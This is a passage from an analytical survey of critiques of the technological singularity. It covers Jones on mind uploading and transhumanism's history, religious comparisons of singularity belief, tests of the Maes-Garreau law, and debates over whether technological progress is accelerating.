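The human brain has about 100 billion neurons and between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to one another. Jones expected researchers to map them all, perhaps within decades, but only in a dead brain. Researchers need an electron microscope to see the finest fibres, and they have to cut the brain into thin slices first. Magnetic resonance imaging works on a living brain but only shows details down to about a millimetre across. The usual proposal for mapping a living brain is to send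 in nanorobots.

Jones believed that the map would also leave out much of what matters. Two synapses that look alike may respond differently, and each changes with time and use, so a programmer who wants to simulate them has to measure the properties of every synapse or work them out from its molecules. The underlying processing is done by proteins, which change shape in response to voltages and chemicals and so open channels, release transmitters and strengthen or weaken connections. Bray had shown that a protein can act like a logic gate, producing one chemical only when certain others are present. An amoeba has no neurons but finds food with networks of such proteins. Jones concluded that the molecule was the basic unit of biological computation, and that a true simulation would have to represent molecules. He thought no foreseeable computer could do this.

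Jones anticipated an objection based on mobile phones. No two phone processors have the same arrangement of atoms, yet engineers can predict what a processor will do without simulating its atoms. They can do so because designers made each circuit element switch cleanly between two states, so small physical differences do not affect the result. Nobody designed the brain to keep its computation separate from its physics in this way, and processing information physically changes the parts of the brain that process it.

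This is a good reason not to assume that a simple model will work, but it does not show that only a molecular one would. Evolution can produce reliable parts without a designer, and a few numbers can sometimes describe what many molecules do together, as temperature and pressure do for a gas. Jones's own argument that molecular processes in the brain are unavoidably random, perhaps ultimately because of quantum physics, supports this possibility. People keep their memories and characters despite this randomness, so the exact position of each molecule cannot be essential to who they are. The randomness also makes his definition too strict. Even a perfect duplicate of a brain would not always do what the original did, so a fair test would require only that the upload behave as the person plausibly might.

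Giulio Prisco, a former manager in European science centres and president of the Italian Transhumanist Association, agreed with Jones that no one now alive will be uploaded. Prisco (2016), in *Review of 'Against Transhumanism' by Richard Jones*, found Jones's predictions more plausible than Kurzweil's, but expected our grandchildren or theirs to succeed. If a mind needs a material with special properties, he wrote, engineers will have to make one. This keeps uploading possible in principle, but gives up the simple picture of a mind as a program that any computer could run. By contrast, *killed by bad philosophy*, an essay in favour of preserving brains for later uploading, holds that the pattern of neural circuitry contains all of a person's memories, skills and personality. If Jones is right, preserving the circuitry without the molecules could lose some of these.

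### Brain maps since Jones wrote

Jones could name only one animal whose nervous system researchers had mapped completely, a worm with about 300 neurons. In October 2024 the international FlyWire consortium published a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. In April 2025 the US MICrONS consortium published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, containing more than 200,000 cells and about half a billion synapses. A human brain has about 700,000 times as many neurons as the fly's. By Jones's figures, it has between 200,000 and two million times as many synapses as the piece of mouse cortex.

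Both groups had to slice dead tissue, as Jones had predicted. But the MICrONS researchers first recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the living mouse, then matched the recordings to the map. The recordings supply some of what he said a dead brain could not, although they don't capture the neurons' molecules.

In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated the whole fly brain to test how much its wiring alone could explain. They used a very simple model neuron, which adds up its inputs and fires when they pass a threshold. The model included the connections and the transmitter each neuron probably uses, but no measurements of individual synapses. It correctly predicted many of the neurons that respond to sugar or water and make a fly begin to feed. A wiring map can therefore explain more than Jones's emphasis on molecules might suggest. But feeding is a reflex that most flies share,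 and an upload would have to reproduce what distinguishes one individual from another, including its memories, which the simulation did not attempt.

### Haldane, Bernal and the Russian cosmists

Jones's second charge concerns where these hopes came from. In the 1920s, several British scientists on the political left expected science to remake human beings as well as their surroundings. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane, later a committed Marxist, imagined children growing outside the womb in *Daedalus; or, Science and the Future* (1924). He compared the inventor to Prometheus, who stole fire from the gods. *A Sketch for a Socialist Transhumanism* (Clarke, 2021) quotes his remark that people had greeted every great invention as an insult to some god.

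The Marxist physicist J. D. Bernal went further five years later in *The World, the Flesh & the Devil*. He observed that people had been changing their environment for thousands of years but had only begun to understand their own bodies in the previous fifty. He expected them to improve on life once they could manufacture it. In *Transhumanism has never been modern*, Jones quotes Bernal's vision of the end, in which people give up their bodies and become clouds of atoms that communicate by radiation, and perhaps finally turn into light. Bernal could not say what would come next, because "from here it is out of sight". This is close to the opaque wall that Vinge described 64 years later, although Bernal's version does not involve computers.

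Jones found a similar ambition in Leon Trotsky, who wrote in 1923 that after the revolution the human species would take charge of its own biological transformation. Jones traced a second line of influence through Russian cosmism, a philosophy that combined religion with space travel. Its founder, the nineteenth-century thinker Nikolai Fyodorov, believed that humanity's task was to gain control of every atom, reassemble the bodies of the dead and settle the resurrected generations on other worlds. Fyodorov deeply influenced the rocketry pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky.

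Prisco (2015), in *The Marxist and Christian Roots of Transhumanism*, accepted this history and called the cosmists and the British Marxists, including Haldane, precursors of the movement. Uploading and nanotechnology clearly resemble Fyodorov's ideas, since they are also plans to defeat death by recording and rearranging atoms, but the resemblance does not show that the plans are mistaken. Jones acknowledged that many good ideas began in religious thought and that not everything in Marxism was bad. He also conceded that people had dreamed of flying for centuries before anyone could do it, but he answered "show me" to those who thought a similar breakthrough was near.

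### Is the future already decided?

Jones most disliked the technological determinism in this inheritance, the belief that technology develops along its own path and that society can only adapt. He thought transhumanists had taken the Marxist belief that history has a fixed direction and applied it to machines. He warned that climate change and resource shortages could reverse the material gains of the past two centuries. He argued that people who regard progress as inevitable make it less likely, because they see no reason to do the hard work it requires.

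The British futurist David Wood replied in the comments. He admitted that many transhumanists sounded like determinists, and mentioned a Facebook group that declared on its banner that the victory of transhumanism was inevitable. But he said this was not the dominant kind of transhumanism. The Humanity+ FAQ discusses threats to human survival and does not promise progress, and writers such as Max More, Hughes and Bostrom emphasise what is possible rather than what is bound to happen. Wood added that assuming a movement must repeat the errors of its ancestors would be another kind of determinism.

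Prisco answered that he and like-minded transhumanists "don't make predictions, but plans". When they say that people will upload their minds, they are stating an intention. This describes Prisco well but Kurzweil poorly, because Kurzweil derives his predicted dates from curves, regardless of what anyone intends. Jones replied to Wood that he was interested in what the wider public absorbed from transhumanism. Kurzweil sold far more books than the subtler writers, so critics had good reason to concentrate on him.

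Both sides have a point, because they are describing different groups. Jones's charge fits Kurzweil and the version of the forecast that most people encountered, but it doesn't fit the writers Wood named, so it fails as a description of transhumanist thought in general. Jones's claim that believers in inevitable progress stop working for it is also doubtful. Trotsky, a counterexample from Jones's own history, thought history was on the side of the revolution and worked very hard to bring it about.

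Prisco also defended wishful thinking, which he said keeps a swimmer going when the shore is barely visible. Jones asked which way people should swim. Another commenter thought competition among secular forecasts would settle this by eventually eliminating the bad ones. Jones was less confident, because bad ideas can do a lot of damage before people discard them.

### Promises and research money

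Jones worried most about the damage to decisions about science. In *The Economy of Promises*, first published in *Nature Nanotechnology* in 2008, he gave the example of the US National Cancer Institute's plan for nanotechnology, which began by mentioning a goal of eliminating suffering and death from cancer by 2015. The plan contains no claim that nanotechnology will achieve this, but a careless reader could easily think it does.

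Jones described how such impressions arise. A researcher writes cautiously about a modest result. The university's press office removes most of the caution and adds that the work "could" lead to a revolution, and journalists then look for experts willing to predict one. Researchers go along with this partly because funding agencies want to hear about economic benefits. They may doubt that their own project will change the world, but they trust that science as a whole will, so they feel able to promise more than they can deliver. Jones also agreed with the philosopher Alfred Nordmann that ethicists who discuss the consequences of an extreme technology lend it credibility, because they move the discussion on from whether anyone can build it.

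Jones feared that the idea of uploading was having a similar effect on brain research. Scientists who build computer models of the brain can benefit from Kurzweil's promises of immortality without making any themselves. Jones expected their work to be fascinating but questioned whether it deserved so much money compared with experiments on the causes of dementia. A reader with several neurological disorders told him that it felt unfair to hear people rule out a new body. Jones replied that research on those disorders was more likely to help people in their own lifetimes.

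Prisco objected to the word "distort", writing that transhumanists are citizens and that citizens who influence public spending are taking part in democracy. He did not want speculative research to displace urgent work, but thought it deserved a modest share of funding because "scouts don't cost too much". His argument is reasonable when advocates describe their chances honestly, but voters who support a project because of a false date do not get what they chose, even though they too are exercising influence.

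Jones's evidence for the distortion is thin. The cancer plan came from a government agency rather than from transhumanists, and Jones himself blamed the way science is funded. Freitas and Merkle complained that there had been "zero years" of intense research on diamond nanomachinery because nobody had paid for it. Jones disputed the figure, since both men had held research jobs in the field, but research that had attracted so little money by 2009 can hardly have diverted much from other work. Computational neuroscience is a more plausible example of distortion, though Jones cited no funder that chose it because of uploading.

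As an example of how public choice could work, Jones described a public dialogue on nanotechnology in medicine that Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council held before deciding which projects to support. He wrote that the results had a significant effect on the decision, but warned that such exercises can also be used to make a settled decision look open. His position was close to that of Carrico, whom he credited with the view that people should talk about many possible futures. Carrico (2015), in *Richard Jones on My Critique of Transhumanist/Singularitarian Futurisms*, was delighted by Jones's suggestion that transhumanism had become the "state religion" of Silicon Valley's free-market politics, in which the rich were told that they deserved their power and would soon have more. Prisco replied that other people were using the same technologies to take power back from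 the rich.

### Superintelligence without nanotechnology

Jones conceded to Anissimov in 2008 that someone could imagine a singularity without Drexler's machines, which he had attacked because they were central to Kurzweil's version. Anissimov defined the singularity as the arrival of intelligence greater than human, and a program running on ordinary computers would meet that definition. Jones's physical objections to Drexler's machines do not affect whether anyone can write such a program, but they do affect what it could do afterwards. A superintelligence trying to cure ageing or build large numbers of tiny robots would face the same physics. It could not stop Brownian motion, though it would be better than people at finding ways round the difficulties.

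The objection to uploading also weakens brain emulation as a route to machine intelligence, and with it one of Chalmers's two reasons for expecting human-level AI. It threatens Kurzweil's timetable too. If each neuron computes with thousands of molecules, the brain performs far more operations than he assumed, and machines would match it later than he predicted. But engineers do not have to copy a brain to build an intelligent machine. A program developed through machine learning could equal human performance without modelling any proteins. Jones twice said that he had other reasons for not worrying about superhuman AI, but both times he put off explaining them.

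His historical charge does not affect Good's argument either, since Good's reasoning about machines that design machines does not draw on Fyodorov's hope of raising the dead. The warning about inflated promises applies to software as much as to nanotechnology, because a false forecast about either can attract money and public attention. Jones also rejected determinism, insisting that "technologies don't develop themselves". This is true of everything that leads up to the first machine able to improve its own design, but if Good was right, that machine would then be an exception because it would develop itself.

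## The comparison with religion

Jones traced some of the movement's hopes to Fyodorov, who wanted science to raise the dead. Many critics argued more broadly that belief in the singularity is itself religious. Carrico wrote of "Robot Cultists", and Lanier, in a passage reproduced in *Jaron Lanier on the Religion of Singularity*, saw "a new religion, expressed through an engineering culture". Popular Science's *The End Is A.I* called the singularity science fiction's "faith-based initiative". *Future of AI 5* (2016), a blog post about machine learning, called the belief "Singularism" and said it had prophets and a day of judgment.

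Critics who compare belief in the singularity to religion may mean that the forecast descends from Christian ideas about the end of the world, or at least resembles them. They may also mean that believers have no good evidence, or that believers are afraid of dying and choose dates early enough to save them. These claims are independent, since a forecast derived from Christian ideas could still be well supported, and people with no fear of death could make a badly supported one.

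### "The Rapture for nerds"

Many American evangelicals expect the Rapture, in which Jesus takes living believers up to heaven before the disasters of the last days. In the joke "the Rapture for nerds", programmers expect a computer to rescue them in the same way. The SF Encyclopedia quotes the phrase from a character in Ken MacLeod's 1998 novel *The Cassini Division*, and Shalizi repeated it in an admiring review, *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds*. Transhumanists made similar jokes about themselves. The business magazine Red Herring (1999) reported that the Extropians, the early transhumanists around Max More, expected life to become very strange by the 2030s and called this "the technorapture".

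Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross used the now familiar phrase *The Rapture of the Nerds* as the title of a 2012 novel. In *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (2012), an online discussion of the book, one reader was sure they had seen the phrase before, and another replied that MacLeod had used it, "approximately". Doctorow had earlier been less certain than the novel's title suggests. In *When the Singularity is More Than a Literary Device*, he introduced an interview with Kurzweil by writing that he could not tell whether the singularity was a technical or a spiritual belief system.

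### Geraci's "Apocalyptic AI"

In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, an article that accompanied his book of the same year, Robert Geraci (2010) compared the popular works of Moravec and Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian texts such as 4 Ezra, 1 Enoch and the Book of Revelation, and found that they tell much the same story. He also visited the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, where Moravec had worked, and surveyed robot hobbyists.

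| | Ancient apocalyptic texts | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong now | Evil forces make good people suffer | Bodies limit what people can learn, and then they die |
| What will put it right | God, very soon | Evolution and technology, very soon |
| The world to come | A new kingdom free of evil | Cyberspace, shared with superintelligent machines |
| The people in it | They have glorified, angelic bodies | They are uploaded minds |
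| The dead | They rise again | Machines simulate them well enough to count as the same people |
| Why it is certain | God has planned it | Progress follows a law |

Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, also saw a parallel in the order of events. Some Christians expect Jesus to reign on Earth for a thousand years before its final destruction, and Moravec and Kurzweil expect technology to create a paradise on Earth before machines replace biological life.

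The match is close for only two authors. Geraci acknowledged that others he grouped with them differed, such as the engineer Kevin Warwick, who expected people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion fits the table badly because it does not require uploading, resurrection or dislike of the body. Kurzweil's version also has no last judgment, since nobody in it is punished for being wicked.

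Geraci went beyond noting a resemblance and wrote that these beliefs result from Jewish and Christian apocalyptic ideas that pervade Western culture. Parallels between texts cannot establish that, because people who fear death might arrive at similar hopes independently. His best evidence is a contrast with Japan. In Shinto, spiritual power can be present in manufactured objects as well as in trees and rivers. When Japanese factories first installed industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals, and workers offered flowers. Geraci argued that this background helped the Japanese welcome robots into public life without any promise of escape from the body. But Japan differs from the United States in many ways besides religion, and he admitted that the subject needed much more data.

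Jones's history fills part of the gap, since Fyodorov did pass a religious hope on to a rocket engineer. James Hughes also accepted a long lineage, describing transhumanism in *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-Millennial Imagination, 1626–2030* as a modern expression of "ancient and transcultural aspirations" that people before the Enlightenment could express only through religion, magical medicine and spiritual practices. If these aspirations are found across cultures, Christianity shaped the Western forecast but was not needed to produce the wish behind it.

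Geraci described the movement more than he condemned it. He credited its writers with intellectual honesty about their spiritual claims, noting that Kurzweil called his own work a "spiritual quest" and wrote of the need for a new religion. He did call this strand of transhumanism an "authentic fake", the historian David Chidester's term for fraudulent practices that nevertheless serve real religious purposes, such as building communities and giving people a sense of meaning. Geraci left open whether the forecasts were accurate. He thought they mattered either way because they affected what the public expected of robots and what governments funded, and he wanted people to debate their religious content openly.

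Geraci was less careful in measuring their influence. In his survey, 30 percent of robot hobbyists had read at least one of the books, but people who read Kurzweil do not necessarily believe him. Many people at Carnegie Mellon told Geraci they had never discussed these claims before. He also treated the 2008 issue of *IEEE Spectrum* that included Jones's article as a sign of the movement's growing importance, though he acknowledged that most of its contributors were sceptical. The issue shows that engineers found the singularity worth arguing about, but not that they had faith in it.

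### Belief without evidence

Geraci could leave aside the truth of the forecast, but the accusation that its believers have no evidence depends on it. Bringsjord and Bringsjord made the most formal version of this accusation in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic* (2011) and expanded it into a book chapter with Paul Bello the following year. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes fideism as the view that faith is independent of reason or even opposed to it.

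Selmer and Alexander Bringsjord begin with propositions they call "weighty-and-unseen". Such a proposition directly implies that some being exists, or that some event occurs, which is momentous and which nobody has yet observed. The claim that the singularity will happen within a century qualifies, as do many religious doctrines. They recognise only three views about when a person may believe something of this kind:

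- Rationalism requires a deductive proof or argument. In its strong form the believer needs an outright proof, and in its moderate form at least one "evident" argument.
- Empiricism requires direct perception of the being or event.
- Fideism holds that a person ought to believe without any evidence, or even because the evidence points the other way.

They then argue that the abstract arguments for the singularity fail and that observable evidence counts against it, because a bright toddler converses far better than any computer. They conclude that belief in the singularity is fideism, which relies on faith rather than reason. They allow that fideism may be acceptable in religion, although Descartes, Pascal and Leibniz thought little of it even there, but they say it has no place in science or engineering.

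The classification leaves out the way people usually form beliefs about the future. A geologist who expects a volcano to erupt within a century infers this from past eruptions and what she knows about magma. She cannot deduce the eruption from first principles or perceive it in advance, yet nobody calls her belief faith. Moderate rationalism might be broadened to include her inference, but then it would also include arguments such as Chalmers's, and the dispute would be about whether those arguments are good.

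In the full chapter, they attacked Chalmers's premise that there will be human-level AI. If human minds can compute things that no ordinary computer can, they wrote, engineers working with ordinary computers could never build a machine equal to a person, so the premise is not certain. Michael Anissimov, replying for the believers, could not see what reason the critics had for supposing that minds have such powers. Even if the supposition were reasonable, the argument would not show that anyone relies on faith, because Chalmers had only given odds for human-level AI and so had already admitted that it was uncertain.

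Vinge also replied that pure rationalism was of little use outside mathematics, and that people planning for an uncertain future should consider several scenarios and watch for signs of each. He did not mind if some of those involved were a little fideistic, because entrepreneurs without any faith would fail less often but would also miss many inventions. This is a sensible defence of people who try to build things, but it does not help anyone judge how likely they are to succeed.

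"Fideist" is probably the wrong word. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *[LINK] Charlie Stross* noticed that the Bringsjords promised to debunk arguments for the singularity, and suspected that Selmer Bringsjord did not know what the word meant. A fideist thinks a belief needs no arguments, so people who offer bad arguments for one are mistaken, not fideists. The Bringsjords might answer that once the arguments have failed, only faith could sustain the belief. This answer works only if the arguments have failed, and their example of the toddler now gives little support for that, since language models hold conversations that no toddler could follow.

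### The Maes-Garreau point

The psychological charge is easier to test, because it implies a pattern in the dates people predict for the singularity. Kevin Kelly made the charge in a 2007 post, *The Maes-Garreau Point*, named after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. Maes worked at the MIT Media Lab, where some of her male colleagues hoped to download their minds into computers. They reasoned that the first superhuman AI could quickly develop the technology to do this, so anyone who lived until then would never have to die.

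Maes gathered the public predictions of downloading that she could find and compared each date with the year the forecaster would turn seventy. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, the years matched in every case. She presented the result in a talk in Austria in 1993 but did not write it up or keep the data, so nobody can now check how many people she included or how close the matches were.

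Kelly collected predictions of the singularity and found that half fell within the forecaster's lifetime, assuming each forecaster lived to 100. He defined the Maes-Garreau point as the latest date a prediction can come true while the person who made it is still alive. He then proposed a law that most favourable predictions about future technology fall before that point.

Kelly's own figures hardly support the law, since half is not most and few people live to 100. The law is also very easy to satisfy, because a 40-year-old forecaster who will live to 100 can choose any date in the next sixty years. Maes had reported a far more suspicious pattern, in which the dates fell close to the end of a normal life. Kelly also suggested a cause unrelated to fear. He thought change seems so fast that people struggle to imagine the world after their own deaths, so they place what they can imagine within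 their lifetimes. He could not fairly mock the other motive, because he ended by saying that he too hoped to live forever.

Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute and Kaj Sotala of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tested the stronger version in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). They used a collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint if a forecaster gave a range, or the year to which a forecaster assigned a 50 percent chance. When someone predicted only superintelligence or a partial AI, he left the date unchanged.

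Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions, and they calculated the gap between the predicted arrival of AI and the forecaster's expected death. A gap of zero would mean that AI arrived just in time. Only 12 of the 55 gaps, or 22 percent, were within five years of zero. If the predictions had been spread evenly from thirty years before the forecasters' deaths to thirty years after, about nine would have fallen in that ten-year window. Under the heading "Nerds Don't Get Raptured", Armstrong and Sotala concluded that the evidence did not bear out the law.

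AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reached the same conclusion by another method. If people predicted that AI would arrive at the end of their own lives, a 30-year-old forecaster would put it about fifty years away and a 70-year-old only about ten. In a later version of the same collection, the correlation between forecasters' ages and the number of years they predicted until AI was −0.017, which is almost zero.

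A critic might suspect the groups behind both tests of sympathy with the forecasters, and researchers at the Singularity Institute had assembled the data. But the data were public, so outsiders could repeat the calculations. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found a serious mistake in Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts, which relied on a misread spreadsheet column. Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The test of lifespans did not use that column. Grace also noticed that several people, including Kurzweil, Good and Moravec, appeared more than once, so the sample contains fewer independent forecasters than predictions.

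A clearer pattern was that 34 of the 95 dated predictions placed AI between 16 and 25 years ahead. Armstrong and Sotala mentioned a common explanation, that such a date is close enough to make the forecaster's work seem important but too distant to embarrass him during his career. This clustering also explains most of what Kelly saw, because anyone under about 55 who says "twenty years" has chosen a date within a normal lifetime, whether or not he is afraid of dying.

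AI Impacts pointed out that fear of death could still influence predictions about uploading or the singularity, because either might save people's lives, whereas human-level AI would not by itself. Maes had studied uploading, and there are no surviving data with which to test her claim.

Kurzweil's date for the singularity, 2045, fits Maes's pattern poorly, because he was born in 1948 and will be 97 that year. His predictions about ageing fit much better. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, he claimed in 2009 that technology would be able to return him to a biological age of forty by 2024. In 2024 he said that by 2029, when he will be 81, diligent people would get back a full year of life expectancy for every year they lived. If these predictions were right, he would live to see the singularity, as Maes would have expected. However, one case cannot establish a law, and he could be wrong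 about ageing for reasons unrelated to his wishes.

### The believers' replies

Some believers denied the resemblance. Singularity Utopia (2011), in *Will the “Geek Rapture” Nonsense Ever Stop?*, called the singularity the opposite of religion because it requires confidence in human abilities rather than supernatural powers. This is a real difference from the Rapture, which does not depend on human engineering. But people can also have too much confidence in human abilities, so the reply does not answer the complaint about evidence. The Mormon transhumanist Lincoln Cannon (2011), in *Technological Singularity as Religious Ideology*, agreed with another writer that the singularity is not itself a religion but is compatible with religious views.

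A better reply is that resembling religion does not make a claim false, a point Jones had largely conceded. When Stross traced the singularity back to Fyodorov, a commenter in *[LINK] Charlie Stross* called the argument "guilt-by-association with some interesting historical tidbits thrown in". Astronomy drew heavily on astrology, yet people still trust astronomers to predict eclipses.

Those who feared superintelligence had another answer, that people do not comfort themselves by predicting their own destruction. In Horgan's interview *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Yudkowsky spoke of working to an unknown deadline and doubted that any law he could reasonably decree would delay AI for very long. His outlook was very different from Kurzweil's promise of endless life, and wishful thinking cannot easily explain it.

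It does not remove the comparison, though, because ancient apocalypses were also full of disasters. The researcher Beth Singler, whose essay Geraci and Robinson introduced, argued that anxiety lies behind both the hopes and the fears about AI. Yudkowsky's institute also hoped that a safe superintelligence would do enormous good, so the same people could have both hopes and fears. But his forecast lacks the assurance that the faithful will be saved. Anxiety might still make someone overestimate a danger, but a critic who suspects this needs a different kind of evidence than Maes and Kelly collected.

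The comparison is most useful for explaining why the forecast attracted people. The theologian Cole-Turner (2012), who compared transhumanist and popular Christian views of the future, observed that a substantial majority of Americans hold religious views about the future. People brought up on such stories would find Kurzweil's easy to follow even if they no longer believed in God. The comparison also helps explain the forecast's style, with its dates and its talk of the universe waking up, and the way believers formed communities. Singler studied avowedly atheist groups that deride religion and aim to perfect human rationality, yet return to religious themes and stories. Geraci mentioned an Order of Cosmic Engineers, founded to make uploading possible, whose members included a programme director at the US National Science Foundation.

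Some scholars have applied the comparison so broadly that it explains very little. Sherbert (2024), in *Transhumanism*, called the movement a "religion without religion", following the French philosopher Jacques Derrida, who held that a secularised concept remains religious. Derrida's example was sovereignty, which kings claimed to hold from God and democrats later claimed for the people. By that standard a general election is also religious, so the label does not distinguish singularitarians from ordinary voters. Sherbert set aside the question of whether the movement's predictions were feasible.

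Kenyon Review's *About the "Singularity"* (2013) called it a mistake to ask whether Kurzweil's idea was accurate, because prophecies are true only as expressions of what their makers think about human beings. That may be the best way to read science fiction, but Kurzweil's claims should also be judged on their accuracy. He predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and a judge can check that by running the test.

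## Whether technological change is accelerating

Kurzweil could put dates on his predictions because he believed that technical change as a whole was speeding up. In *Singular Simplicity*, Alfred Nordmann (2008), a philosopher of science at Darmstadt, argued that he had seen less progress in his lifetime than his parents had in theirs, and even less than his grandparents had. The article appeared in the same special report of *IEEE Spectrum* as Jones's article on nanotechnology.

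### A grandmother's lifetime

Nordmann compared his grandmother's lifetime with his own. She lived from the 1880s to the 1960s. During those years people adopted electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, most vaccines and all antibiotics, and child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80 percent. Nordmann was born in 1956. He granted that computers and the birth-control pill had changed a great deal since then, but thought that little had come of the moon landings and that biotechnology and nanotechnology had not yet affected him at all.

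One reader had the same impression but decided he was wrong after listing what had changed since about 1957, including pocket calculators, MRI scanners and container shipping. Neither list settles the question, because nobody has a rule for comparing the importance of a telephone with that of a search engine. Carrico's objection to any general measure of technology applies to Nordmann as much as to Kurzweil.

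Child mortality can be counted, but it cannot keep falling by the same number of lives. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 children die young. A fall of 80 percent saves 160, and a second such fall saves only 32 more. Medicine could therefore improve as fast as before and still make less difference to most families. Nordmann's evidence suggests that the effect of technology on ordinary lives has slowed, but engineers' abilities could still be growing faster.

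Nordmann also discussed a chart of productivity since prehistory that he thought had misled intelligent people. The line is almost flat until about 1750 and then nearly vertical. He attributed the bend to the spread of capitalism, since new markets and a finer division of labour can raise output without new inventions. Inventions such as the steam engine surely contributed too, but he was right that output does not measure invention. A nearly vertical line does not even prove that the growth rate rose, because anything that grows by a steady percentage eventually looks like that.

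Economists try to measure technology's contribution to economic growth by calculating total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, Robert Gordon (2016) found that total factor productivity in the United States had grown since 1970 at barely a third of its rate between 1920 and 1970. Its growth sped up for about a decade from the mid-1990s, as businesses adopted computers and the internet, and then slowed again. The measure misses much of the value of free services such as online search, but it also missed much of the value of antibiotics and electric light, so correcting it would not clearly favour the recent period. Gordon's figures support Nordmann's view of his grandmother's century, at least for the United States.

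### Two measurements and a forecast

Nordmann's second objection was that singularitarians extended Moore's law indefinitely and then applied its curve to biotechnology, nanotechnology and the study of the mind. The law had worked well as a forecast partly because chipmakers adopted it as their road map and spent vast sums to keep up with it.

Nordmann gave the example of links between brains and computers. In 2002 people could send a computer 2 bits a minute through such a link. By 2006 they could send 40, which he equated with five letters. Some people inferred that the links would be as fast as speech by 2020.

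Two measurements can fit very different forecasts. If growth is linear, the rate rises by 9.5 bits a minute each year and reaches 2 + (18 × 9.5) = 173 bits a minute in 2020. If the rate continues to multiply by 20 every four years, it reaches 40 × 20³·⁵, or about 1.4 million bits a minute, in the same year. The table converts these rates into words, using Nordmann's eight bits a letter and six characters a word, including the space. Eight bits overstates the information in a letter, since readers can often guess the next one, but it puts all the figures on the same scale.

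| | Bits a minute | Words a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Measured in 2002 | 2 | 0.04 |
| Measured in 2006 | 40 | 0.8 |
| 2020, straight line | 173 | 3.6 |
| 2020, constant growth rate | 1.4 million | 30,000 |
| Ordinary speech, roughly | 7,200 | 150 |

The links would have overtaken speech by about 2013 at a constant growth rate, but not until about 2760 with linear growth, so neither calculation gives a date of 2020.

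Researchers have since come much closer to speech than the straight line implied. In *A High-Performance Speech Neuroprosthesis*, Francis Willett and colleagues (2023) decoded 62 words a minute from a woman who could no longer speak clearly, but got about a quarter of the words wrong. Sean Metzger and colleagues reached 78 words a minute the same year, with another patient and a much smaller vocabulary. In *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis*, Nicholas Card and colleagues (2024) got 97.5 percent of words right, at about 32 words a minute in conversation. In 2025 some of the same researchers reported an implant that produced a synthetic voice almost without delay, although listeners could make out little more than half the words.

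The optimists were wrong about the date, but Nordmann was also too pessimistic about the obstacle. He thought the links would remain tedious because users had to concentrate hard to send each bit, and that removing this effort would require far more knowledge of how thoughts correspond to events in the brain. The speech implants avoid this problem without a theory of thought. The patient tries to talk, and a program learns from recordings which brain signals accompany which sounds. But a device that decodes attempted speech cannot run much faster than speech, so progress with this method should level off near 150 words a minute, far below the 2020 rate implied by constant growth.

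### Kurzweil's chain of curves

In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) also warned against careless extrapolation. He said that forecasters may extend a straight line only on a chart with a linear time scale and a logarithmic scale for the quantity, and that they must also check that suitable methods exist to sustain the growth. The forecast about brain links fails the second test because its supporters had not identified a successor to the 2006 method.

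Kurzweil thought computing passed both tests. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil 2001), he plotted the computing speed that a thousand dollars would buy, using 49 machines from across the twentieth century. That speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. The machines used five successive technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits.

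In Kurzweil's account, each technology follows an S-curve, with a slow start, a steep rise and a levelling off. When engineers could shrink vacuum tubes no further, they turned to transistors, and growth continued on a new curve. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over. He expected progress across successive technologies to speed up, partly through the feedback in his law of accelerating returns and partly because success attracts more money. Evidence that one technology is reaching its limits therefore does not refute him, since he predicted such limits.

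Lanier asked whether Kurzweil had chosen points to fit the curves he wanted. Kurzweil answered that adding more machines made the trend clearer, and asked whether anyone imagined that a calculator from 1901 could offer better value than a computer from 2001. This is a good answer for computing but a poor one for Kurzweil's charts of the whole history of life and technology, where someone has to decide which events count.

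### Modis's objection

Theodore Modis, a physicist and professional forecaster, had supplied the data for those charts. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), he explained that he had collected fourteen lists of milestones from the Big Bang to the internet. One list had arrived without dates, so he added them himself. Another consisted of his own guesses, and a third came from an assignment that a biology professor had posted online. Kurzweil counted the average of thirteen of the lists as another list and claimed fifteen independent sources.

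Modis's main objection was that nothing in nature grows exponentially forever. The usual equation for an S-curve is dX/dt = aX(1 − X/M), where X is the amount so far, M is the ceiling and a sets the pace. While X is small compared with M, the part in brackets is close to 1 and growth looks exponential. Growth is fastest when X is half of M, and then slows. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) calculated that when the S-curve reaches 13 percent of its ceiling, the matching exponential is already about 15 percent above it.

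Modis then tried to estimate how much growth was left. Kurzweil had written of the "knee" of an exponential, where it seems to turn sharply upwards. Modis pointed out that an exponential has no knee, because the apparent bend moves with the chart's scale. He nevertheless reinterpreted the knee as the moment when growth begins to affect society seriously. He argued that this happens only after a process has passed about 10 percent of its ceiling, much as a seedling below a tenth of a tree's final height may not survive. On this reasoning, computing could grow to at most about fourteen times its level at the time.

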